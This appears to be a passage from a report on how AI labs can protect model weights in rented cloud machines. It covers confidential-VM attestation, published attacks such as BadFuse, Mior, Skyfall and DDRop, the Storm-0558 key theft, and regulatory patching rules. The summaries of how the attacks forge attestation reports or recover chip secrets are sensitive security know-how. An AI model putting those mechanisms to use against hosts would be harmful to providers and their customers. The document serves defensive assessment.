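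AMD's attestation report lists four sets of firmware versions. "Current" is the set running now, and "launch" is the set that was running when the guest started. "Reported" is the set used to derive the signing key, and "committed" is the lowest set the provider can roll back to. The newest report format also lists which fixes are active, because a host can run newer firmware without a particular fix turned on.

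Intel publishes a list that matches TDX versions to its security advisories, so a verifier can tell which known flaws an old host still has. This can fill gaps in a provider's notices. For example, Google's August 2026 notice of TDX fixes gave no completion date, but a customer with a TDX guest could have checked its attestation reports for the new version. Intel disclosed critical flaws in its TDX software that November (Kovacs, 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*), so customers will probably need to do this again.

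Amazon's attestation report lets a lab release a key only to the right guest software, but it contains no information about the host's patches. A lab using a confidential GPU needs separate reports from the processor and the GPU.

### Withholding a key from an out-of-date host

Suppose a lab encrypts its model weights and keeps the decryption key on its own server. It rents a confidential VM on an AMD Genoa processor and wants to know whether the host has the fix for CVE-2024-56161, which AMD disclosed on 3 February 2025. The Hacker News (2025), citing a Google bulletin, reported that the processors used an insecure hash function to check the signatures on microcode updates. A host administrator could therefore load malicious microcode and break the guest's protection.

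AMD gives the minimum microcode version for Genoa as 0x0A101154. Attestation reports contain only the last two digits of this number, 54 in hexadecimal, which is 84 in ordinary decimal. The lab sets 84 as its minimum. (It would also set a minimum for the security processor's firmware, which works the same way.)

The guest creates a temporary public-private key pair and includes a hash of the public key in its request for an attestation report. In this hypothetical case, the report lists microcode version 72. Its signature is valid, so it came from a genuine AMD chip, but the version is too low. The lab's server therefore withholds the decryption key, and the guest cannot read the encrypted weights.

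The provider then installs a new BIOS and reboots the host. The chip runs version 84, but it may keep signing with the version 72 key for a while, because AMD needs time to make the new key's certificate available.

| | Before the update | Chip updated, reported version not yet raised | Reported version raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current microcode | 72 | 84 | 84 |
| Reported microcode | 72 | 72 | 84 |
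| Does the lab release the key? | No | No | Yes |

In the middle column, the host already has the fix, but the lab is safer waiting for the reported version to reach 84 than accepting the current version as proof. Anyone who had stolen the version-72 key could sign a report with any number in the current-version field. Once the reported version reaches 84, the lab encrypts the decryption key with the guest's temporary public key, so the host can pass the message on but not read it.

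The provider could later roll back to version 72 unless it has also raised the committed version. A strict lab would therefore require a committed version of 84 as well, and would ask for new reports while the guest runs.

Attestation lets a lab refuse an unpatched host, but it can't make the provider patch sooner. If the lab raised its minimum patch level on the day AMD disclosed the flaw, it might shut down its own inference service until the provider patched its hosts.

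The lab also has to know which version to require. AMD sent the Genoa fix to server makers on 16 December 2024, seven weeks before it disclosed the flaw. A lab that saved its attestation reports might have seen the version rise in that time without knowing why. AMD did not list its newest generation, Zen 5, as affected until 7 April 2025, two months after the disclosure, so labs using those chips had no minimum version to set before then.

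### What the report leaves out

AMD designed SEV-SNP assuming that the hypervisor may be hostile. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) states that the design relies on the cloud provider only to keep the guest available. The attestation report therefore does not include the hypervisor's version.

Attestation reports cover the chip's patch level but not the hypervisor's. An AMD host could have the newest microcode and still run a version of KVM with CVE-2026-99312, which The Hacker News covered in November 2026. The guest's attestation reports would look the same before and after the provider fixed KVM. A lab could have used attestation to check for AMD's microcode against Inception, but not for the fixes to Januscape, PwnEscape or the Safe RET gap, because those were all in the host's Linux kernel.

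The gap matters less for a confidential VM than for an ordinary one, because an attacker who used CVE-2026-99312 to copy a confidential VM's private memory would get encrypted data. But several attacks on confidential VMs start with taking over the hypervisor, so an old hypervisor flaw and a new processor flaw could together expose the VM.

The report also omits the board's BIOS, its management controller and most network hardware. SEV-SNP does not rely on the BIOS or the management controller, much as it does not rely on the hypervisor, but an attacker can use either to prepare an attack on the parts it does rely on. Shen and Qin, for example, used the management controller to replace the firmware on their test server.

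Attestation gives limited information even about the guest. It measures the software the guest started with, so the measurement does not change if someone later breaks in through a flaw in that software.

### What the large clouds offer

The first confidential GPU machines from Microsoft and Google each had a single NVIDIA H100, with AMD's technology at Microsoft and Intel's at Google. These machines suit small inference jobs better than large training runs. AWS introduced SEV-SNP in 2023 on three general-purpose machine types, all with AMD Milan processors and no GPUs. A lab could use one of these as a login server, but it would have to ask its provider whether attestation is available for a large GPU cluster.

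The provider also affects how much a customer can learn about individual hosts. Some AMD reports include a number unique to the chip, so a customer could record when each host it used received an update. But AMD lets cloud providers sign reports with their own key, which does not identify the chip. With such a report, the customer still learns the version on its current host but cannot recognise that host later.

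None of the three hyperscalers appears to publish a log that lets customers check which hypervisor version a host is running. Such a log is possible when one company controls the whole system. Apple publishes the software builds for the servers behind some of its AI features, and its devices send requests only to servers that can prove they run a published build. But Apple designed those servers for its own services and does not rent them as virtual machines.

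### Attacks on confidential VMs

A minimum version helps only if the attacker cannot falsify the report and a fixed version exists.

| Attack | Access needed | Result | Would a higher minimum version help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcode-signing flaw (2025) | Administrator on the host | Malicious microcode | Yes |
| BadFuse (2026) | Control of the host and its board firmware | Forged reports for any version | No, on Milan chips |
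| Mior (2026) | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a GPU | Reading and changing memory; false measurements | Probably, once hosts have the fix |
| Skyfall (2026) | Hypervisor | Reading register values and a disk key | Probably, once hosts have the fix |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical, to fit a device between processor and memory | Access to protected memory | No |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical, to probe the memory connection | Theft of an Intel signing key | No |
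| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, to probe newer DDR5 memory | Theft of an Intel key used to certify reports | No |
| DDRop (2026) | Brief physical access, then control of the host | Forged Intel reports | No |

AMD fixed the microcode-signing flaw with new microcode and, on some processors, new security-processor firmware that lets guests check for the fix. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161*, the complete fix requires a BIOS update from the server's maker. A customer could not install that update from inside the guest.

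BadFuse is more damaging because it breaks the link between the version and the signing key. Shen and Qin demonstrated it on Milan, the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP. AMD disclosed a flaw in the security processor's built-in startup code in 2021, and Shen and Qin used it to run their own firmware. AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the chip's secret, but not from writing to them. Writing can change a 0 to a 1, but not a 1 to a 0.

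In one of Shen and Qin's two methods, the attacker sets a single bit of the secret to 1, reboots the server and checks whether the signing key has changed. If it has, the bit was originally 0. After repeating this for all 256 bits, the attacker knows the whole secret and can sign a report for any firmware version.

AMD told the researchers in April 2026 that it saw no need to act, because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. This is a weak answer for customers, because version numbers are supposed to expose hosts that run old firmware, and the attack lets such a host pass as fully updated. AMD cannot change the flawed startup code on existing Milan chips. A lab can protect itself by refusing reports from Milan chips, which it can identify because AMD's certificates show the processor family.

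### Mior and Skyfall

Mior belongs to a series of attacks by researchers at ETH Zurich. Most of them target the table that records who owns each page of an AMD server's memory and who may use it. The security processor fills in this table at startup. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) broke SEV-SNP with a single write to this table.

The researchers then found other attacks. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) misdirected the chip's internal connections so that the table was not set up properly, and also forged attestation reports. Tom's Hardware described the method as working every time. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the security processor write values the researchers had chosen. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) could read and change the memory of a "fully attested" guest by making the security processor use out-of-date copies of memory.

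For Mior, the researchers redirected the security processor's writes to a graphics card they controlled. The security processor apparently reads the values back to check them, and the card returned the expected values. Startup finished normally, but the security processor never filled in part of the real table. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team could then read and write a confidential VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts.

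In another test, the team copied a harmless guest's measurement into a malicious one. The malicious guest's attestation reports then described the harmless software, so a lab that checked everything correctly could have handed over its decryption key. XCA's *Mior* (2026) calls the attack "software-only" because the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the hardware. The team tested it on one Zen 5 processor and thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be vulnerable.

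The published test falsified the guest's measurement, not the firmware version. If attackers cannot use Mior to obtain the signing key for a newer firmware version, labs can exclude vulnerable hosts by requiring the patched firmware.

In the Skyfall attack, a hypervisor deliberately makes a guest fail to start. By then, the processor has loaded part of the guest's saved state into its cache, and it does not clear that data. The hypervisor can then recover the data using the Transient Scheduler Attacks described earlier. *The Hacker News* reports that the researchers obtained a disk-encryption key this way, although they had altered the test guest to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They believe a real attacker could instead step through an unaltered guest until the key appeared. *SKYFALL* also reports recovering decrypted microcode.

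AMD's firmware fix for Mior and microcode fix for Skyfall are dated 12 August 2026, three months before the attacks became public. But AMD did not plan to give server makers the wider platform updates until November for Skyfall and December for Mior. A lab that demanded every fix on the day of disclosure might have found no host that qualified.

### Attacks that need physical access

The other attacks in the table involve the connection between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, but an attacker with physical access to the server can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the two.

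Battering RAM uses a cheap interposer to make two addresses point to the same place in memory. The interposer does this only after the server has started, so it avoids the startup check for such duplicates. AMD had added that check in response to BadRAM, an earlier attack that made a memory module report twice its real size. WireTap and TEE.fail observe encrypted data as it travels to and from memory. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so repeated patterns can reveal secrets. WireTap attacked SGX, an older Intel technology that protects individual programs, while TEE.fail also attacked the newer TDX.

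In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device that makes memory discard chosen writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. The parts cost $159, and the researchers say an attacker could install the device in minutes. The rest of the attack runs in software. On Intel TDX, they gave a malicious guest the measurement of a legitimate one, and Intel's software signed a valid attestation report for it. They could also switch a victim's guest into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt, and read its memory.

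AMD has declined to fix most attacks of this kind. In its reply to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigation because physical attacks were outside SEV-SNP's scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which appears to be its reply to Battering RAM, gives the same reason. Intel also treats attacks through memory interposers as out of scope.

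The exclusion is defensible as a description of what the product does, since protecting large amounts of memory against replayed or discarded writes would probably slow servers down, and cloud providers guard their buildings. But Asad and colleagues point out that the company running the hypervisor usually owns the hardware too, so customers who use the product to avoid trusting a provider's software must still trust the same provider not to tamper with its servers.

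### Would a state respect the limit?

A state that wants a lab's weights has no reason to limit itself to attacks within AMD's or Intel's published scope. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways it could get physical access: through an employee or contractor, by tampering with equipment before delivery, or by legal compulsion. A state could easily afford the device. Finding a server that held the weights and reaching it unnoticed would be harder, although one visit might be enough, because a single inference server often holds a complete copy of a model.

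Forged reports could make even that visit unnecessary. Suppose a state has stolen the encrypted weights from a lab's storage and owns a TDX server with a DDRop device. It could start a malicious guest on that server, give the guest the measurement of the lab's real software, and request the decryption key from the lab's server. The lab's server would send the key if it checked only the attestation report.

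A lab can make this harder by checking where a report comes from. It could accept reports only from chips that the provider confirms are its own or, on AMD, only reports signed with the provider's own key. The state would then need access to one of the provider's servers, and a government could order that access in its own country. For a lab worried about that government, the data centre's location may matter more than the microcode version in the report.

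## The Storm-0558 breach and what Microsoft's customers could see

A state that wants a customer's data can also attack the provider's login system, which requires neither a hypervisor escape nor physical access to the data centre. In 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a fault in Microsoft's identity systems to read the email of senior American officials. Customers were in much the same position as tenants on an unpatched host, because they depended on security work inside Microsoft that they could neither do themselves nor inspect.

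### An old key and a missing check

When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, an identity system issues a token, which the service accepts in place of a password. The system signs each token with a secret key, so anyone who steals the key can make valid tokens for other people's accounts.

Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a major outage linked to that process. It had no automatic alert to tell staff that an old key was still active.

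A consumer key should not have worked on business email. But in 2018 Microsoft began publishing details of its consumer and business keys in one place, and its mail systems started using that combined list in 2022. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the mail developers wrongly assumed a shared software library checked which kind of key had signed a token. With the stolen key and this flaw, the group could open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

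### The State Department's alarm

The group was reading mail by mid-May 2023. It may have started earlier, but Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. Microsoft did not notice the intrusion, but on 15 June the US State Department's security staff saw odd activity in their mail system. The next day, a rule they had written themselves, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts, and they told Microsoft that day.

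The rule searched a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records each time a program opens messages in a mailbox. Microsoft supplied that log only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. CISA later recreated part of the attack and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. But buying the licence would not have been enough to detect them. State's staff had three years' experience of tracking unusual access to mailboxes, whereas the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations studied this log closely.

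Microsoft at first assumed the intruders had stolen passwords or infected people's devices. British investigators followed its early advice and spent two days collecting victims' devices, which did not help the investigation. Microsoft realised on 26 June that someone was signing their own tokens with its key, and it had shut the group out by about the end of the month.

Microsoft eventually counted 22 affected organisations and 503 personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. TechTarget's *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* reported the company's first public figure, which was about 25 organisations. The victims included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China. Storm-0558 downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department, and nobody has published a total number of emails for all the victims.

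The other victims had trouble finding out what they had lost. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that the group had taken data two days earlier, but logs Microsoft later handed over showed access from 6 June. The premium logging Microsoft switched on for Commerce recorded only new activity, and the part of its own records that Microsoft shared was too incomplete for Commerce to make a full assessment.

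Some individual victims distrusted the notices. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email prompting him to change his password might be fraudulent. He changed the password without using the link, and learned from the FBI a month later that someone had broken into his account. Other people dismissed Microsoft's messages as spam, so the FBI arranged to notify every account owner it could identify.

### What the Board could find out

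The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, brought together government officials and private experts to investigate major cyber incidents. It interviewed 20 organisations about the Storm-0558 breach, and Microsoft gave it briefings and written answers. It also heard from Google, AWS and Oracle about how they protect their own login systems. No ordinary customer could have obtained this much information. But when the Board asked how Microsoft was considering correcting one of its public statements, the company replied that the answer was legally privileged.

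The Board concluded that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Its best evidence was the comparison with other providers. Google had redesigned its system to record most tokens in a database as it issued them, so a forged token would have no matching record. AWS signed each request so that the signature authorised only that one action, and Oracle gave every customer a separate pair of keys. The Board thought measures like these would have helped prevent, limit or detect the attack.

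These descriptions came from the competitors themselves, but the Board's argument holds if even one of the measures was practical. A customer choosing a cloud in 2022 could have read about AWS's public signing method but could not have discovered that Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer keys.

### Six months with the wrong explanation

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 got the key, and on 6 September 2023 it published an explanation. According to Microsoft, a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, called a crash dump, which contained the key. Staff had moved the dump to a less protected network, and the group had reached it there through an engineer's account. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft and called this the "most probable mechanism", but it described the crash dump itself as a finding, and TechTarget reported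 it as one.

Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. It realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate and told the Board so in November. It also told the Board that the errors were "not material", and it did not publish a correction until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft still thinks the key probably leaked through operational mistakes and a compromised engineer's account, but it had not established this when the Board finished its review. The Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

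The error mattered to customers because the September post also said that Microsoft had corrected the faults it described. A customer could reasonably have concluded that the weakness behind the theft was fixed. If the attackers had obtained the key another way, that weakness might still have existed. Customers could not check Microsoft's account themselves, and without the Board's questions they might have waited much longer for the correction.

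### Microsoft's response

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the Board's report. By then Microsoft had changed its logging. In July 2023 it announced that customers with standard licences would get detailed email-access logs at no extra cost, and that it would keep standard logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. The Board later recommended that all providers keep logs for at least six months.

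Microsoft also replaced its other signing keys in the summer of 2023, and it now forbids staff to move crash dumps out of the protected environment. In November 2023 it began the Secure Future Initiative, a security programme on which it publishes progress reports. In September 2024 it reported that it was generating, storing and automatically replacing its login keys in dedicated security hardware. In April 2025 it reported moving the consumer signing service onto confidential VMs.

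*Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), an article by a member of the Board, credits Microsoft with "significant effort" on its foundations. Customers can confirm the logging change in their own logs, but they have only Microsoft's word for the changes to key storage.

### Who could investigate now

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the Board's members. Puri (2026), a critic of the decision, writes in *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board* that they were then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American phone and broadband networks.

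No federal body appears to have taken over the Board's work. CISA could still help a government department respond to a breach, as it did in 2023, but it has lost around 1,000 workers, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026). Some regulators can inspect the providers that banks use, but that does little to help an AI lab.

Members of Congress have proposed replacements for the old Board. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for a board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). That board might examine an AI lab more readily than the lab's cloud provider, and a stolen signing key might fall outside its remit unless the thieves had used AI. The board proposed in a bipartisan bill in November sounds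 closer to the old one (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Until Congress passes such a bill, customers will have to rely mostly on providers to investigate themselves.

### Flaws that customers do not have to patch

Customers could not have fixed the flaw in Microsoft's token checks, and cloud providers traditionally did not disclose flaws of that kind. CVE numbers helped people work out which software to update. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) describes the old view that customers with nothing to install needed no further information to stay secure. That view makes sense if CVEs are only for tracking updates, but a customer deciding how far to trust a provider would also want to know how often serious flaws turn up and how long they last. The Board therefore asked providers to publish CVE entries for all their vulnerabilities, including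 those that customers did not have to patch.

In June 2024, Microsoft promised to assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services, even when customers did not have to do anything. The CVE programme had recently changed its rules to encourage, but not require, companies to disclose any flaw that could cause significant harm. Google Cloud announced a similar policy later that year, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*.

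Google's bulletins show the value of the policy and its gaps. In 2026 Google Cloud disclosed CVE-2026-14934, a critical flaw that could have let one customer take over another's repositories in three of its data and coding products. Google had already fixed it, so under the old practice customers might never have heard of it. But in September 2025 it announced that it had fixed flaws in Looker Studio, a reporting tool, that gave unauthorised access to data. It rated them "high", one step below critical, and listed no CVE number.

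Another "high" flaw, which could have let an attacker take over a customer's project, did get a number, but late. Google Cloud says it patched the flaw on 11 December 2025, and the bulletin came out about nine months later, in September 2026. Google may have had a reason to wait, but during those months customers did not know there was anything to investigate.

Amazon's commitment is less clear. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* offers CVE numbers that "support customers in addressing" flaws, including those in services such as EC2. Elsewhere, AWS promises bulletins and CVE entries for flaws with "actual or potential customer impact". Neither statement clearly covers a critical flaw that AWS fixes before anyone exploits it, because AWS could decide that customers have nothing to address and were never at risk.

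Amazon publishes many vulnerability records. GCVE counted 139 in the 180 days up to autumn 2026. In one of them, for the Neptune database, Amazon told customers who had not enrolled in automatic updates to install a new version. The total doesn't show how many records were for flaws that AWS fixed without customers having to do anything.

A hypervisor flaw can therefore go unreported at all three companies if the provider finds it, fixes it live and rates it below critical. The provider usually sets the rating itself, and ratings can be wrong, as Red Hat's was for CVE-2026-99312. A published entry may also omit the date when the provider finished its repairs, as AWS's notices did in 2023.

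### The Entra ID flaw of 2025

The new practice faced a hard test a year after Microsoft adopted it, when a flaw was found in Entra ID, the service that manages logins for Microsoft's business customers. Microsoft's own services used special tokens to act on behalf of a customer's users, and an old interface to Entra ID failed to check which customer a token came from. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes how someone could therefore use a token from a test account to impersonate an administrator at almost any other organisation. The 2023 mail flaw was similar, because the mail system accepted a genuine signature without checking what the signer was entitled to open.

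An administrator can grant themselves access to everything a customer keeps in Azure. For an AI lab, that could include stored model weights, no matter how well Microsoft had patched the hosts.

Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. Few customers could have updated their own systems that fast. Microsoft disclosed it as CVE-2025-55241 on 4 September, 49 days after the fix. The entry, *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, but its description only repeats the title. Customers learned what the flaw could do from Mollema's article 13 days later.

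Microsoft told The Stack that it had issued the number "to maintain transparency" and had found no evidence of abuse. Microsoft was already retiring the old type of token and sped up that work after the report. Practical 365 pointed out that the flaw had gone undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative. SecurityWeek argued that a notice telling customers they don't need to do anything can create a false sense of security.

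The notice was correct about the repair, but the CVE entry didn't help customers find out whether anyone had used the flaw against them. Mollema and two other researchers developed a search for the unusual log entries that an intruder's changes would have left, and Mollema published it with the article.

The search could not find an intruder who used the old interface only to read data such as user lists, security settings and keys for unlocking encrypted laptops, because Microsoft did not generally offer customers a log of that activity. The State Department had been able to pay for the log it needed in 2023, but customers in 2025 did not have that option.

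## What regulated customers can demand of cloud providers

Federal agencies and banks rent from the same hyperscalers as AI labs, but laws and regulators support them when they ask how a provider patches its hosts. They have much more right to information about patching than to fast patching. If they cannot make a provider deliver a fix by a certain date, a lab negotiating alone probably can't either.

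| | FedRAMP (United States) | Digital Operational Resilience Act (European Union) | Critical third parties regime (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a deadline for fixing hosts? | Yes, depending on severity | No | No |
| Who sees proof? | Federal agencies that use the service | Financial customers, through their contracts, and EU regulators | Regulators, with some information for financial firms |
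| Can a customer inspect? | Mostly through independent assessors | Yes, for important services | Only under its own contract |
| What is the penalty for delay? | Possible loss of certification | None directly, but fines for withholding information | Public censure or limits on business |

### The older American deadlines

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for US government use. Its older rules give providers 30 days from discovery to fix critical and high-risk flaws, 90 days for moderate ones and 180 for low ones, according to FedRAMP's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)*. An exception applies when a supplier has not yet released a fix. For example, a provider waiting for new microcode has to check with the chip maker every month and use other means to reduce a high risk to a moderate one within 30 days.

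Each month the provider uploads an inventory and a list of open flaws for its federal customers to review. After certification, the provider doesn't have to list a flaw found by scanning until it is overdue, so a hypervisor flaw fixed on day 29, before its deadline, need never appear. An agency that wants the raw scan results has to ask for them in its contract. Independent assessors check the service once a year, and they can accept tests of a sample of identical servers.

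FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* (2025) suggests that agencies ask a cloud provider for an explanation when five or more high-impact flaws are over 30 days old, and for a formal corrective plan when five or more pass 60 days. Suspension and revocation come later. The playbook counts distinct flaws rather than affected machines, so one hypervisor flaw left open on 10,000 hosts would normally count once and, by itself, trigger neither request. Agencies can set stricter triggers.

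### The rules that start on 7 December 2026

FedRAMP had planned to make new vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027, but moved the date up to 7 December 2026 after the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive on faster patching. FedRAMP called the old monthly scans "insufficient". Providers that are not ready can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP (2026) says it will revoke their certification.

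The new deadlines depend on how much harm a flaw could do to federal customers, whether an attacker could trigger it from the internet, and whether anyone is likely to be able to exploit it. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets these times for Class D, the strictest class:

| Possible harm | Exploitable from the internet | Exploitable, but not from the internet | Unlikely to be exploitable |
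|---|---|---|---|
| N5: debilitating for several agencies | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |
| N4: debilitating for one agency or disruptive for several | 2 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| N3: disruptive for one agency | 8 days | 16 days | 64 days |
| N2: narrow effects | 24 days | 96 days | 192 days |

The time allowed starts when the provider finishes its own evaluation, which should take no more than two days in Class D. A provider can meet the deadline by reducing the possible harm instead of removing the flaw. Turning off nested virtualization might have been enough for Januscape.

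Suppose a provider finds a similar guest-to-host escape and decides that attackers cannot trigger it from the internet. The provider then has three days from detection to evaluate the flaw and reduce the harm if it rates the flaw N5, or 18 days if it rates it N3. DigitalOcean took eight days after disclosure to patch its fleet against Januscape and OVHcloud took about 11, so both would have been late under an N5 rating but on time under N3.

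FedRAMP requires providers to evaluate flaws and report on them ("MUST"), but it only expects them to meet these times ("SHOULD"), which leaves some room for exceptions. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, is stricter in public. When companies complained that they lacked the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days, he replied that such companies should not be allowed to sell to federal agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026).

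### What agencies will be able to read

Federal customers could use the new monthly reports to work out how long a provider took to address each flaw. Public security notices usually leave out the dates needed for this, as AWS's 2023 notices on processor flaws did. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires a provider to give the times of each flaw's detection, completed evaluation and every reduction in possible harm, along with the final outcome. The provider also has to explain any flaw that is overdue.

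The agency may not know which flaw a report describes, though. Providers must include their internal tracking number but not a CVE number, and they must leave out sensitive information that would probably help an attacker. Read literally, the rules would also require providers to report embargoed flaws, each with a tracking number, dates and a severity. Customers got less than that during the Spectre and Meltdown embargo, but an agency still couldn't use it to work out which machines to avoid.

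If a provider has not fully dealt with a flaw after 192 days, or does not intend to, the flaw becomes an "accepted vulnerability" and the provider must explain why it has accepted the risk. FedRAMP recommends that agencies generally review only overdue and accepted flaws rated above N2, so agencies may not read many of the dates.

These reports are for federal customers and others with a recognised role in the certification. An AI lab that rents the same service has no general right to see them, but it can check FedRAMP's public Marketplace. According to FedRAMP's list of changes, the Marketplace has since July 2026 shown a service's certification history and whether the service is under a corrective plan.

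### Deadlines for flaws under attack

CISA keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Its earlier directive set deadlines for fixing them and required agencies to report progress, but did not penalise late agencies, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Its June 2026 directive, BOD 26-04, sets deadlines of three to 60 days for the flaws it treats as more urgent. The deadline depends on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attack can be automated and how much control it gives the attacker. In the most urgent cases, agencies must also check whether someone has already broken in.

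The directive binds agencies and reaches contractors only through their contracts, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains, so CISA told agencies to review those contracts. The directive covers cloud services even if FedRAMP has not certified them, but IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) notes that the agency remains responsible for compliance. An agency could therefore miss its deadline because of a host it cannot patch. AI labs depend on cloud providers in the same way, but without this legal duty. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, from the law firm Wiley, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

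CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities will probably be of little help with hypervisor flaws in the largest clouds. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number and there is evidence of attacks, and a flaw in a provider's private hypervisor may have neither.

The government can get information quickly through emergency directives. On 25 February 2026, CISA issued one about flaws in Cisco networking equipment, and FedRAMP asked certified providers to report their status by 5 p.m. on the 27th. According to FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency and Binding Operational Directives*, the program collects such answers centrally and tells agencies not to question certified providers individually, because duplicate requests slow everyone down.

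### How FedRAMP has enforced its rules

In July 2026 FedRAMP tested whether providers answered its urgent emails. Ten of 662 certified services did not reply after repeated attempts, and FedRAMP (2026) named them publicly and threatened to revoke their certification within two weeks unless they produced a plan. None of the ten was a hyperscaler's main cloud, and FedRAMP acted because they had not replied, not because they had patched slowly. FedRAMP does not appear to have publicly revoked a large cloud's certification for patching late.

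FedRAMP has also been reluctant to refuse a large provider. Dudley and Burke (2026) report in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* that federal reviewers of a major Microsoft cloud product complained in 2024 of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation". Microsoft had for years failed to explain fully how it protected data moving between servers, but FedRAMP authorised the product anyway. If the US government could not get a complete answer about encryption before approving a product, agencies may struggle to get one about patching once they depend on it.

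### European banks and their right to inspect

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. When a cloud service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the firm's contract to include precise performance targets, notice of developments that could seriously affect the service, and "unrestricted" rights to access, inspect and audit the provider. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance. DORA does not specify how many days a provider has to fix a host.

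AWS, Google and Microsoft now offer financial customers standard terms written to meet the act. Most customers would struggle to negotiate these terms without it. More detailed EU rules also require a bank to set deadlines for its own patches and to check that its suppliers handle flaws and report at least the critical ones. These rules give the bank a good reason to ask about the hypervisor, but they don't oblige the provider to follow the bank's deadlines.

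EU regulators can also question the largest suppliers directly. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they designated 19 companies as critical on 18 November 2025, after collecting financial firms' records of their technology contracts. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* lists AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them. CoreWeave is not on the list. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* still gave the total as 19 in July 2026.

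Each designated company has a lead overseer, which can demand documents, inspect data centres and make recommendations. Article 35 specifically mentions recommendations on rolling out patches. The company has 60 days to say that it will comply or explain why it won't, which is longer than most of the rollouts described so far took. If it refuses, the overseer can publicise the refusal, and national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service.

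DORA enforces the right to information with fines. A designated cloud provider that withholds documents, obstructs an inspection or fails to report on its remedies can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day, for up to six months. For a provider with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that would be up to €1 million a day. The fines do not apply to slow patching or to rejecting a recommendation to patch faster. No overseer appears to have announced a fine or published a refusal by a designated provider yet.

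### Pooled audits and SOC 2 reports

A single bank may lack the staff to audit a hyperscaler, and a provider would not want thousands of banks visiting separately. EU rules therefore allow pooled audits, in which several customers agree on what to examine, send one team and share its report. In 2020 the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, made up of European financial firms, audited Google Cloud this way. The findings do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the auditors checked how long Google took to fix hypervisor flaws after learning of them.

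A pooled audit could check hypervisor patching better than a visit to the building, because looking at a server doesn't reveal its hypervisor version. The auditors would need the provider's patch records and a way to check them against a sample of hosts. They would also have to choose the sample themselves, because the provider could otherwise show them the hosts it patched first.
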